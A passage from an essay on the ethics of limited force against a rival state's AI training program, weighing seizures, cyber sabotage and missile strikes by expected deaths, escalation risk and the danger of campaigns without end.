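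A margin also works better than a fixed limit on the probability of war, because a fixed limit ignores how bad the war would be. A 10 percent limit would forbid a 20 percent chance of a border clash that kills 500 people (100 expected deaths) but allow a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 50 million (1 million expected deaths).

A defender of Brunstetter might reply that the presumption was meant only as a heavy burden of proof on anyone who risks war, not as a number. It would then be much the same as the margin, and the disagreement with Frowe would be mostly about where to state it. A should set the margin before its analysts do the calculation, or they will be tempted to choose one that gives the answer they want.

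### Why B's reply counts against A

A's officials have to count the risk that limited force leads to war, even though B's generals would be the ones to order the attack. We usually blame the person who makes the final choice, but others can still be responsible for foreseeing it. Suppose police know that a kidnapper will probably shoot his hostage if they storm the house. The kidnapper would be the murderer, but the police would still have to count the hostage's likely death before deciding to go in.

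If other people's wrongful reactions count in full, a state can protect itself by threatening to overreact. B could announce that it will treat any restriction on chip sales as a cause for war, and A would then have to give up export controls that were harmless in themselves. To avoid this result, some philosophers give less weight to harm that someone else would wrongly choose to do.

That discount may be fair for export controls, but it doesn't help A much with the missile strike. The strike would very probably be an armed attack, so B would have a right to defend itself. A can't discount a response that B is entitled to make. It could perhaps discount a wildly excessive response, such as bombing a city over one lost shipment of chips, but that would mean giving less weight to the deaths of people who had done nothing to deserve it.

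A's estimate that the strike would cut the danger by 15 percent depends on B probably choosing to rebuild in the open. To be consistent, A also has to count B's choices when estimating the risk that the strike leads to war.

### Surveys on retaliation

Researchers have studied retaliation for cyberattacks in some detail, mostly with American subjects. In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published a survey experiment on whether people care about the means of an attack or only its effects. They described an attack on an American power plant and asked respondents how the United States should reply. Schneider's 2018 slides for NSI, a research company, show nine scenarios, in which the attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear and the effects included economic damage and loss of life. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than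 after other attacks, even when they thought the attacks were of similar magnitude.

*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes another survey that found a similar reluctance. Of 800 people recruited online to choose a response to a crisis, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred a minor escalation by diplomatic or economic means, and 18 percent wanted to escalate with offensive action.

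These experiments support A's assumption that the cyber operation is less likely to start a war than the missile strike. Because Kreps and Schneider varied the means and the effects separately, they could show that the means matters even when the effects are the same. But the respondents were members of the American public imagining an attack on something the country could repair, while B's leaders might believe that their country's survival depended on the training run A had just ruined. Even 18 percent would be worrying if it applied to the few people around B's president.

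### Wargames

In a wargame, players take the part of officials in an invented crisis, and researchers record what they do. The wargame that The Monkey Cage reported alongside the survey had similar results. Players acting as decision-makers in Beijing seemed to prefer to wait and see, gathering intelligence and lobbying other governments instead of launching offensive cyber operations.

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a much larger game, with 580 players. Some teams learned of a way to break into the enemy's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems were vulnerable to such an attack. The researchers tested whether uncertainty about the technology leads players to strike early or hold back, and whether certainty leads them to attack the enemy's weapons more aggressively.

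The greater danger came from teams that were overconfident in their cyber access and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. Fear of their own weakness gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but teams worried about their own systems were drawn, to a lesser extent, to automating launch decisions or delegating them in advance.

This suggests that if A's hackers have access to B's data center, A's own officials may become too confident that they can control what follows. Wargames are useful for exposing this kind of danger because players make a series of decisions and have to deal with the results. They are a poor source of probabilities, though, because the players don't face the losses of a real war.

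RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game much closer to A's problem. Players compete to build advanced AI and may use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down. RAND presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

### The record of cyber incidents

Other researchers study real incidents. A Cato Institute paper by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used data on 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Few were aggressive attacks meant to have a decisive effect, and attacks neither provoked nor deterred further attacks. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) quotes Schneider as writing that researchers were coming to agree that "cyberattacks aren't unusually escalatory."

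Even if none of the 272 operations caused a war, that record would not quite rule out a 1 percent risk of war per operation. At that risk, the chance of seeing no war in 272 operations would be about 6.5 percent. At a 2 percent risk, the chance would be about 0.4 percent (0.98 to the power of 272), so the typical operation must be safer than that.

A's operation wouldn't be typical, though. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that scholars attribute states' restraint partly to the small effects of most cyberattacks. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) likewise expect states to answer cyber incidents with physical force only in rare circumstances, because the incidents do limited harm. Wrecking a program B considered vital would do very great harm, so the usual reason for restraint would be missing.

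States also choose which operations to carry out. If they have avoided those most likely to provoke a war, the peaceful record partly reflects their caution and is weak evidence of what would happen if A were less cautious.

The risk may also depend on timing. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations have relieved pressure in the fairly stable years since 1991 by giving leaders options less threatening than bombs, but that the same capabilities can be destabilizing in an acute crisis. A race would be such a crisis if one side thought it had only weeks left before it lost everything.

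In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have confined most cyber activity to tactical uses. He expects AI to alter all three, though not equally. If he is right, incidents from before 2016 will become less useful every year for estimating the risk that limited force leads to war.

Only a few past cases are comparable to the missile strike. Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, did not strike back after Osirak. Syria did not retaliate in 2007, and Israel helped by saying nothing, which let the Syrian government avoid public humiliation. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire. None of these targets had nuclear weapons, and all were much weaker than the countries attacking them. A nuclear-armed B might be more willing to hit back, or both sides might be more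 afraid to continue, and three cases are too few to show which.

### When leaders might attack an AI program

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked when the prospect of AGI might lead a government to start a preventive war. They analyzed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. War seemed relatively more likely when a state was trying to preserve its own AGI monopoly than when it was trying to stop a rival from gaining one. The RAND report on the same research, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

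Their framework has four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well the available ways of preventing it would work;
- how much those ways would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

According to Import AI, the odds of an attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Exercises at RAND partly support this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage recommended a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the US government's normal decision-making process, in which someone might have asked about escalation.

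The comparison between the scenarios doesn't fit MAIM well. In MAIM, the state that is behind sabotages the leader, but Burdette and Demelash think the state that has already won is more likely to attack. If they are right, A should worry about what it would do itself after winning.

However, their conclusion that war is unlikely doesn't show that A's missile strike would be unlikely to start one, because they estimated how likely leaders are to attack at all. A needs to know how likely war is once it has attacked, and that probability could be high even if such attacks are very rare.

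### What the game models add

RAND has also studied the AI race with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose either a baseline program or an accelerated one that gives risk reduction a lower priority. Exactly one country develops AGI, and the payoffs depend on which one does. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of hurrying, both countries tend to accelerate, although both might do better by slowing down together.

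This model helps explain why B might keep going despite the danger, but it doesn't include attacks, so it doesn't show what B would do after one.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual sabotage dominates in a prisoner's dilemma played once. An example with invented payoffs shows the reasoning. If states A and B both refrain from sabotage, each gets 3 points. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. Whatever B does, A gains a point by sabotaging (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), and the same is true for B. Both therefore sabotage and get 2 points each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had refrained.

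Now suppose that any sabotage, by either side, also brings a 20 percent chance of a war that would cost each state 10 points, which is an average cost of 2 points each. If B refrains, A now gets 3 by refraining and only 2 by sabotaging, so it should refrain. If B sabotages, A gets −1 by refraining and 0 by sabotaging too, so it should sabotage. The game is now the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. The result depends on the cost and likelihood of war, which A was hoping to learn.

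Root then added powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes to his model, and each made the instability worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because players who meet again can punish cheating, which often helps them cooperate. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which uses a different model, suggests why a race to AGI may be different. As rivals come to believe that AGI is close, they have less time left to punish cheating, so the threat of punishment deters less.

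Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating in that model, but not cheating by a state that just wants to be first. Deterring that kind of cheating requires rivals to be able to detect it, which they can do only if governments have made their own AI industries transparent. A can use these models to identify which conditions make restraint easier, but not to estimate whether the chance of war after a strike is 2 percent or 40 percent.

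### Does MAIM's ladder steady or provoke?

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on AI facilities. They claim that MAIM, if carefully maintained, can both discourage destabilizing projects and prevent escalation. The ladder is meant to keep each act of sabotage small.

Critics at RAND responded in March 2025, the same month the strategy was published, with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr summarizes the case against the strategy in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Since no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could also block the attack, so the threat of sabotage gives states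 a reason to hurry.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to racing but worry about how long it can stay mild. As algorithms and hardware improve, developers will eventually be able to make progress without big data centers. They also warn that a government might consider firing missiles at a data center to uphold deterrence, which would risk nuclear war.

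An escalation ladder works only if both sides rank actions the same way. Schneider's slides for the Hoover Institution (2020) quote a definition of escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A may place the cyber operation on the second-lowest rung, but if B regards any attack on its training run as an attack on its survival, A has escalated under this definition.

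Secret sabotage can also mislead its target. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

Some of the fear may be groundless. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon shares Delaney's doubt that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, and adds that the defender can use decoys and move its weapons. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller observes that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may still attack to prevent that loss.

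States have spied on and disrupted each other through cyber operations for decades without going to war over it. This record gives MAIM's defenders some support on the milder actions but very little on the more severe ones. Two states might come to tolerate mutual sabotage of vital programs, but nobody has tried it, and neither side would know the other's limits at the first attempt.

### Working the sum

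A's analysts assume that a war between A and B would kill 1 million people. They put the added chance of war at 0.1 percent after seizing the chips in A's own port, 2 percent after the cyber operation and 20 percent after the missile strike. These figures are invented, like the others. The research supports ranking the three actions in this order, but it doesn't establish how much each one raises the chance of war.

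The expected deaths from war are then 1,000, 20,000 and 200,000. The table adds the direct deaths to these figures and compares the totals with the expected deaths avoided, which come from the earlier estimates of the threat and of each measure's effect.

| Measure | Expected deaths caused, including war | Expected deaths avoided, 10 percent threat | Expected deaths avoided, 2 percent threat | Result |
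|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing the chips | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | Passes at both |
| Cyber operation | 20,005 | 50,000 | 10,000 | Passes at 10 percent, fails at 2 |
| Missile strike | 200,050 | 150,000 | 30,000 | Fails at both |

The missile strike avoids more deaths than either alternative and still fails, because the risk of war outweighs what it achieves.

If the threat is 10 percent, the cyber operation does best, saving a net total of about 30,000 lives, compared with 9,000 for the seizure. If the threat is 2 percent, the cyber operation causes about 10,000 more deaths than it prevents, while the seizure still saves a net total of about 1,000 lives. The seizure breaks even at a threat of 1 percent, the cyber operation at about 4 percent and the strike at a little over 13 percent.

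If the analysts can't decide between 10 and 2 percent and give the two figures equal weight, the average threat is 6 percent and the cyber operation avoids 30,000 deaths, so it passes. It would still pass if they gave the higher figure only slightly more than a quarter of the weight. An official who wants the operation therefore has to show only that the threat might be large, which is very easy to argue about a superintelligence.

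The assumed size of the war matters just as much, because a small disagreement about the worst case can reverse two of A's verdicts. If one war in 50 between A and B turned nuclear and killed 100 million people, while the others killed 1 million, the average toll would rise to almost 3 million (0.98 × 1 million + 0.02 × 100 million). The cyber operation would then cause about 60,000 expected deaths and fail even at the 10 percent threat. The seizure would cause about 3,000 and fail at the 2 percent threat.

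### What the sum leaves out

A measure that passes the sum may still violate the rights of the people it kills, and it still needs a just cause.

Other omitted considerations favor force. A fears losing its independence as well as its people's lives, and a state may sometimes fight for its independence even if surrender would save lives. Doing nothing may also risk war, if B's success would tempt it to attack or make a third state panic. If a measure lowered that risk, A should subtract the reduction from the war risk the measure adds.

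A war could also make the original danger worse. B's engineers might abandon their safety tests in wartime and hand an unfinished system to the army. A's figure for deaths avoided assumes that B keeps working under roughly peacetime conditions, so it is too high if war breaks out. Every figure also covers only a single use of each measure, but a state that sabotages a rival once may have to do it again.

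Nobody knows the inputs to this estimate because no nuclear-armed state has ever openly attacked an AI program that another nuclear-armed state considered vital. Surveys, wargames and past incidents each resemble this case in some respects, but there is no agreed way to derive a percentage from them. Even B's leaders may not know how they would react.

At the 10 percent threat, the missile strike breaks even at about a 15 percent chance of war, so it fails at 20 percent and would pass at 14. An analyst under pressure could change the 20 to 14, and no one could prove her wrong. If A had first required the benefit to be at least twice the harm, the strike would pass only if the chance of war were below about 7.5 percent, and the analyst would have to defend a much larger change. Under the same requirement, the cyber operation still passes at the 10 percent threat, and the seizure only just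 passes at the 2 percent threat.

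## Keeping limited force from becoming permanent

State A's analysts judged each measure as if A would use it once. But if A halts the training run and State B repairs the damage, A's officials will face the same danger a few months later with the same tools, and they will probably want to use them again. Critics of looser rules for limited force think states usually repeat it in this way. They think that once a state is allowed to use force for lesser reasons, low-level conflict becomes normal and has no obvious end.

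This danger differs from escalation. A campaign of small attacks might never start a war and still kill people every year for a generation.

### What keeps a small campaign going

In *Wading Knee-Deep into the Rubicon* (2020), Brunstetter observes that limited strikes take fewer lives and less money than war does, but also achieve much less. A government about to invade a country has to ask whether the result is worth thousands of its soldiers' lives. An official deciding on the fifteenth raid weighs only the lives and money that raid would take against its benefit, and nobody ever has to approve the total for all fifteen.

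Limited campaigns also lack the usual endings of a war, such as a surrender or an armistice. A state that uses limited force isn't trying to defeat its enemy, so it can't wait for a surrender, and if it denies the conflict exists, it can hardly negotiate a treaty to end it.

Cleaner methods reduce opposition at home, because voters who hear of none of their own soldiers dying and few bystanders killed have less reason to demand that their government stop.

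Secrecy hides how many operations a government has carried out. If a newspaper uncovers two out of forty, the public can't object to the other thirty-eight. Even inside the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agency may each know only how many they have carried out themselves.

These causes need different remedies. Publishing the total would deal with the secrecy, for example, but it wouldn't tell anyone when to stop.

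### Moyn on humane war

Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, makes the best-known argument about cleaner methods in his 2021 book *Humane*, which is that efforts to make war less cruel have helped Americans accept war without end. He warns that limited uses of force may be "especially apt to endure in time and spread in space". Moyn writes about law and does not discuss jus ad vim, but Christian Braun calls the book arguably the most powerful critique of limited force in *But Is It Good Enough?*.

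In the Center on National Security's *Reinventing War* (2021), an interview about the book, Moyn says he took its central idea from Leo Tolstoy, who compared humane war to the campaigns to make slavery gentler. Reformers who bargained with slaveholders for better treatment left their property rights intact, and people who profited from slavery at a distance could feel easier about it. Moyn agrees with the historian Winthrop Jordan that these reforms helped slavery last longer. He admits that Tolstoy's fear about humane war was premature, since war grew less humane for most of the following century, but thinks armed drones have now made it relevant.

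Moyn's main modern example is Barack Obama, who said in 2013 that American forces would carry out a drone strike only with near-certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured, a stricter standard than the law of war. Moyn calls this "cosmetic prettification" because it made a wider war look acceptable. A peace activist interrupted Obama's speech defending the policy, and Moyn finds it telling that she urged him to use force more humanely rather than end the war. Obama told the audience that "this war, like all wars, must end". Eight years later President Biden withdrew the last troops from Afghanistan but promised to go on fighting terrorism there without a ground war. Moyn described the result as "at once endless and humane" in The New York Times' *America Is Giving the World a Disturbing New Kind of War*.

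In Review of Democracy's *Samuel Moyn on the US’ Attempt to Humanise its Imperial Burden* (2021), Moyn calls the cause of humane war good and noble, and says that it may sometimes entrench war and sometimes not.

Even this cautious version may get the cause wrong. Americans protested more against the Vietnam War than against the later war in Afghanistan, but they also had more to lose. Some 2.7 million Americans served in Vietnam, many of them conscripts, and about 58,000 died. About 7,000 American service members died in Afghanistan and Iraq together, and there was no draft. The public may have protested less because Americans faced less risk themselves, regardless of what happened to foreign civilians.

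A different objection is that little of this is new. *Not Humane, Just Invisible*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, traces the blurring of war and policing through the history of liberal empires, long before Obama. If that is right, the public tolerates such wars mainly because it doesn't see them.

For State A, the dispute over causes makes little practical difference, because a cyber operation would combine all the suspected causes of public indifference. It would endanger none of A's people, would probably kill nobody in B and would be secret.

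### Enemark on force without an end

Christian Enemark, who studies the ethics of drones at the University of Southampton, calls force of this kind *vis perpetua*, or perpetual force. He defines it by what a government intends, because nobody can know how long a campaign will last. He asks only that governments be able to conceive of the campaign ending and want it to end, not that they commit to an exact date.

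Enemark thinks the American drone campaigns may fail even this modest test, because their purpose is to manage risk. A government that wants to keep the risk of terrorism low measures its success by attacks that don't happen. Ten years without an attack might mean the enemy is beaten or that the strikes are still holding him back, so the government never learns whether it is safe to stop.

Police also manage crime without expecting to abolish it, and few people think they should disband. Enemark answers that police work under strict limits. They normally have to arrest suspects and let a court decide what happens next. A drone campaign can last as long as policing does, but without those limits. It also moves the danger from the attacker's soldiers, who stay safely at home, to people who live near the targets.

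In *The enduring problem of ‘grey’ drone violence* (2021), Enemark rejects the label "force short of war" for drone strikes outside war zones. He concludes that a government violates the right to life when it keeps up a campaign against one suspected terrorist after another.

An effort to hold back a rival's AI program is also risk management. If A sabotages B's program for five years and no disaster follows, A's officials may credit the sabotage and continue it, even though B's system might never have been dangerous.

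### Brunstetter's reply

Brunstetter shares much of this worry. He wrote his theory partly in response to what he considers the Obama administration's abuses, and he accepts that his rules have to answer the permissiveness critique, the complaint that his broader causes for force make violence too easy to justify.

Brunstetter, in *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force*, relies mainly on rules about the aftermath. He allows force two aims, restoring a modest order and containing an urgent threat, and bases his re-establishment and containment principles on them. He counts order as restored once ordinary law enforcement can take over. After that, he gives diplomacy the main moral role, and he wants the two sides to move toward conciliation, which means dealing with the grievances behind the conflict. He also proposes rules on when to stop using force, which he calls *jus ex vi*.

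A government that followed these rules would have an achievable aim and a duty to seek a settlement. Finlay's review of the book, *Daniel R Brunstetter* (2023), explains that Brunstetter prefers modest aims because grander ones worked out badly in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya.

Brunstetter lists several ways containment can fail, including an enemy unfazed by the force and a "recurring last straw". According to The Strategy Bridge, he then allows a state to fall back on limited punitive force, which it may use continually to keep the evil in check. That looks very much like the perpetual force Enemark condemns, although Brunstetter still insists on maximal restraint.

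Brunstetter's argument for this fallback is that punishment can restrict a state more than self-defense does. Punishment answers a particular past wrong, so it can be finished, while a state can always find another future attack to prevent. This is a good point about open-ended prevention, but it counts against A, because B has done nothing that A could punish and A's only justification is preventing future harm.

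In his review essay, Braun tries to reconcile Brunstetter and Moyn. He accepts limited force as a legitimate tool but wants governments to work harder at making it unnecessary, before and after a conflict, through mediation, demobilization, reconciliation and development. He would go further than Brunstetter and include reducing poverty and slowing climate change. Those measures are better suited to terrorism and civil war than to a race between two rich states. The closest equivalent for A and B would be an agreement on inspections or limits, but repeated sabotage would make such an agreement especially hard to reach.

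### Twelve years over Iraq

Walzer counted the no-fly zones over Iraq as force short of war, so they are a fair test for both sides. American, British and French aircraft began patrolling northern Iraq in April 1991, after Saddam Hussein had crushed a Kurdish uprising. Patrols over southern Iraq began in August 1992. France later withdrew, but the patrols continued until the invasion of March 2003.

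The northern zone did a great deal of good. Kurdish refugees came home, held elections in 1992 and largely governed themselves. A Strategy Bridge article on no-fly zones counts those over Iraq as politically successful, and Iraq never shot down a piloted aircraft on these patrols. The southern zone achieved less. Saddam's government kept draining the southern marshes and driving out their inhabitants, which it could do without aircraft.

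The bombing also grew. After four days of heavy American and British air strikes in December 1998, Iraqi gunners regularly challenged the patrols and the pilots struck back. American newspapers reported in August 1999 that the pilots had fired more than 1,100 missiles at 359 targets in eight months, and few people outside Iraq paid much attention.

By then the aim had shifted to removing Saddam, which Congress had made American policy in October 1998. The patrols could not achieve that. From mid-2002 American commanders used them to prepare for the invasion. Their air commander, General Michael Moseley, later said that his aircraft had dropped 606 bombs on 391 targets before the war began. Officials had publicly described those strikes as responses to Iraqi fire.

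The critics are therefore right that the campaign had no built-in end and that it made the invasion easier. But the invasion doesn't prove that containment had failed. Inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons afterward, so the combination of embargo, inspections and air patrols had apparently worked better than the US government believed. Brunstetter calls this "shaky containment", in which doubt remains about whether the enemy is contained. If that doubt lasts long enough, governments can abandon containment even when it is working.

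Iraq also shows the danger of a rigid deadline. If the patrols had stopped in 1995 under a deadline set in 1991, Saddam's army might have attacked the Kurds again. Coady's figure of some 300 civilian deaths is a heavy toll, but ending the northern patrols could have led to far more deaths.

### The drone campaigns in numbers

A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush signed a congressional resolution authorizing "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. It set no end date or geographical limit. The United States later used this authority to fight groups in several countries, including some groups that did not exist in 2001.

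The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Bush and 563 under Obama, most of them by drones. The US government first published its own total in 2016, reporting 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from January 2009 to the end of 2015, or about one every five days. Officials estimated that these strikes killed between 2,372 and 2,581 fighters and between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same years.

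These figures support what critics say about secrecy. The government did not publish a total until the campaign had been running for well over a decade, and even the Bureau's lowest estimate of civilian deaths was more than three times the government's highest. Some of the gap may come from how officials defined a fighter. Journalists reported in 2012 that officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a fighter unless later intelligence proved him innocent.

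Other evidence supports Brunstetter. In letters that American troops found in his house, Osama bin Laden advised his followers to leave the Pakistani region of Waziristan because of the aircraft overhead, so the strikes did disrupt al-Qaeda. The campaign in Pakistan also wound down without a treaty, from more than 100 strikes in 2010 to fewer than ten in each year after 2015. The last known strike was in 2018. So a limited campaign can end, although American air strikes in Somalia were still going on in 2025.

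Drone strikes also spread to other governments. Enemark (2023) notes in *Moralities of Drone Violence* that only the United States, Israel and Britain used armed drones for about fourteen years after 2001. Pakistan joined them in September 2015 with a strike in Waziristan. By the time he wrote, one database listed fourteen states that had carried out drone strikes. Cheaper technology explains much of this spread, but the later users could also cite years of American strikes in countries where the United States was not openly at war. States that saw A sabotage B's program without consequences could similarly treat the sabotage as a precedent.

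### Persistent engagement

The United States has adopted a policy of continuous action in cyberspace. In 2018, US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, set out a doctrine called persistent engagement. Its planners assume that rivals are always probing American networks, so American operators should always be working against them, often inside foreign networks. The Pentagon called this "defend forward" in its strategy that year.

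Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett supplied much of the theory. In their 2017 article *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, they argued that threatening retaliation works best against rare and obvious attacks, while most hostile activity online is constant and too mild to justify a serious reply. They expect rivals who interact every day to work out tacitly what each will tolerate.

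Two known operations illustrate the practice. During the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread political propaganda on social media. In 2020 it disrupted TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out, but its operators had much of it running again within weeks. Both operations were small, and neither caused a crisis.

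Jason Healey of Columbia University wrote in *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019) that constant friction could calm rivals as they learned where the limits were, but he worried that each side could instead read the other's operations as aggression and do more in return. He thought officials should decide in advance what evidence would show which was happening.

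Persistent engagement does not aim for a final victory, and its defenders don't promise one. That may be tolerable for operations that block propaganda or evict intruders, much as people accept permanent policing. It is much harder to accept for operations that destroy things a rival considers vital, because the argument for continuing indefinitely depends on each operation being minor.

### Why A would have to keep sabotaging B

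B can repair whatever A damages. In the earlier example of growing computing power, B lost 90 percent of its chips and replaced them in about eleven months, so A would have to attack roughly once a year to keep B from recovering fully. Even the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 didn't settle the dispute over its nuclear program for long.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that if MAIM deters bids for dominance as they intend, rivals will seldom have to carry out the threat. A permanent threat need not mean permanent conflict. The nuclear powers have threatened each other for decades, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

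If sabotage really were that rare, the risk would be much lower. Four cyber operations in twenty years, at 2 percent each, give about an 8 percent chance of war. So MAIM's defenders need to show that use would be rare, and there are several reasons for doubt:

- The lower steps of their ladder consist of espionage, covert sabotage and cyberattacks, which is where Cyber Command's own theorists gave up on deterrence.
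- A threat that costs A little to carry out doesn't prove that A is determined. B may not believe it until A has acted, perhaps more than once.
- If B advances in small steps, as Delaney thinks a state could, A may respond with equally small attacks.
- A threat of cyberattack needs upkeep. B replaces machines and fixes flaws, so A's agencies would have to keep breaking in just to be able to act later.

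The last point is the biggest difference from nuclear deterrence. A missile in its silo does nothing to the other side until someone fires it, but A's code would already be inside B's data center, where B might find it and take it for the start of an attack.

States may learn to recognize each other's limits, as Fischerkeller and Harknett expect, but under MAIM they would do so through many operations, each of which carries some risk of war.

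### Who keeps count of covert operations

Deniability makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible for a covert operation. Voters can't judge an operation they don't know about, and allies can't object to it. The people under attack often know more than the attacker's own public does. Villagers in Waziristan could hear the drones for years before Obama spoke openly about the strikes in 2012. Legislators who receive secret briefings usually have to rely on the agency that ran the operation for evidence that it worked.

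American law puts some checks on covert action. The president must sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must inform the intelligence committees of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. They can protest in private and try to cut off the money, but they have no veto and can't tell the public.

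Most military cyber operations fall outside the rules for covert action, because in 2018 Congress classed secret military operations in cyberspace as a traditional military activity. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations. The committees also receive regular briefings, so a few legislators can track the total number of operations if they want to. But notice given after an operation comes too late to help them decide whether a series of operations should begin.

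The War Powers Resolution of 1973 normally requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without congressional approval to withdraw them within 60 days. When that deadline passed during the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces were in little danger. On that reading, the methods safest for the attacker are also the most likely to escape the deadline.

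Publishing casualty totals afterward is another check, but governments can easily drop it. In 2016 President Obama ordered an annual report on deaths from U.S. strikes outside areas of active hostilities, and President Trump canceled the requirement in 2019. Israel's Supreme Court set a firmer check in 2006, when its judgment on targeted killing required an independent investigation after each such attack.

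A could adopt something similar for sabotage. An inspector with the right clearances could examine each operation afterward, count the harm and report to people who had no part in approving it. This would do little for B's citizens, who would still have no say, but at least someone in A's government would know the total harm and have no reason to play it down.

### Twenty cyber operations

The cyber operation passes the earlier test if B's program carries a 10 percent chance of disaster. It would prevent an expected 50,000 deaths and cause an expected 20,005. Nearly all of those 20,005 deaths come from a 2 percent chance of a war that would kill 1 million people.

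Suppose A carries out twenty such operations over several years, and its officials approve each one using the original figures. Each approval looks sound by itself, but if each operation avoided 50,000 deaths, all twenty would avoid 1 million, which is the entire expected toll of the disaster. The figures would then imply that the danger was gone, even though B was still training models.

The risk of war also grows with each operation. Each has a 98 percent chance of not starting a war, so the chance that none of the twenty starts one is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67 percent. That leaves a 33 percent chance of war and about 332,000 expected deaths from it, plus at most 100 direct deaths.

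B would also adapt, for example by watching its networks more closely, so later operations would achieve less. Suppose the twenty operations together avoid only 300,000 expected deaths. The campaign would then cause about 32,000 more expected deaths than it avoids, even though every operation passed the test.

The table shows how this happens if each operation avoids about 16 percent fewer deaths than the one before, for a total of 300,000 deaths avoided after twenty operations.

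| Operations so far | Chance of war | Expected deaths caused | Expected deaths avoided | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent | 20,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 11 percent | 114,000 | 202,000 | 88,000 |
| 10 | 18 percent | 183,000 | 256,000 | 73,000 |
| 15 | 26 percent | 261,000 | 287,000 | 26,000 |
| 20 | 33 percent | 332,000 | 300,000 | −32,000 |

On these figures, A should stop after the sixth operation. The sixth prevents about 20,700 deaths, just over the 20,005 it causes, and the seventh prevents only about 17,300. If A requires the benefit to be at least twice the harm, it should stop after the second.

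A's analysts can account for the declining benefit of repeated operations within ordinary proportionality, as Frowe would point out, provided that they work out the benefit of each operation anew. They could easily reuse the old figure by mistake, because A can see that a training run has stopped but can't easily see how much less the interruption matters to B than it did the first time.

The 33 percent figure is based on the same risk for every operation. B might get used to the sabotage, which would lower the risk of later operations, or it might put up with nineteen and go to war over the twentieth. Nineteen operations without a war would be weak evidence that the danger was never real, though A's officials will be tempted to treat them as proof. Even at a 2 percent risk each, nineteen operations would pass without a war about 68 percent of the time.

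### Limits to set before the first operation

A's officials should judge the whole campaign before they approve any part of it. They need to estimate how many operations it would take, what the later ones would achieve as B adapts, and the combined chance of war. If they believe one operation will be enough, they should write down why B won't start again. One office should count the operations of every agency involved, since two agencies with ten operations each create the same risk as one agency with twenty.

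They should also set an end date. Congress set none in 2001, so later presidents never had to ask it to renew the authority. A could let permission for sabotage lapse after six months or two operations, whichever comes first, and require officials to make a new case with new estimates. The Kurdish example is a reason to allow renewal. But renewal can become a formality, so the people who run the operations should not decide whether to renew. B might also be tempted to wait out a deadline it knew about, but A can keep the date secret from B while telling its own legislators.

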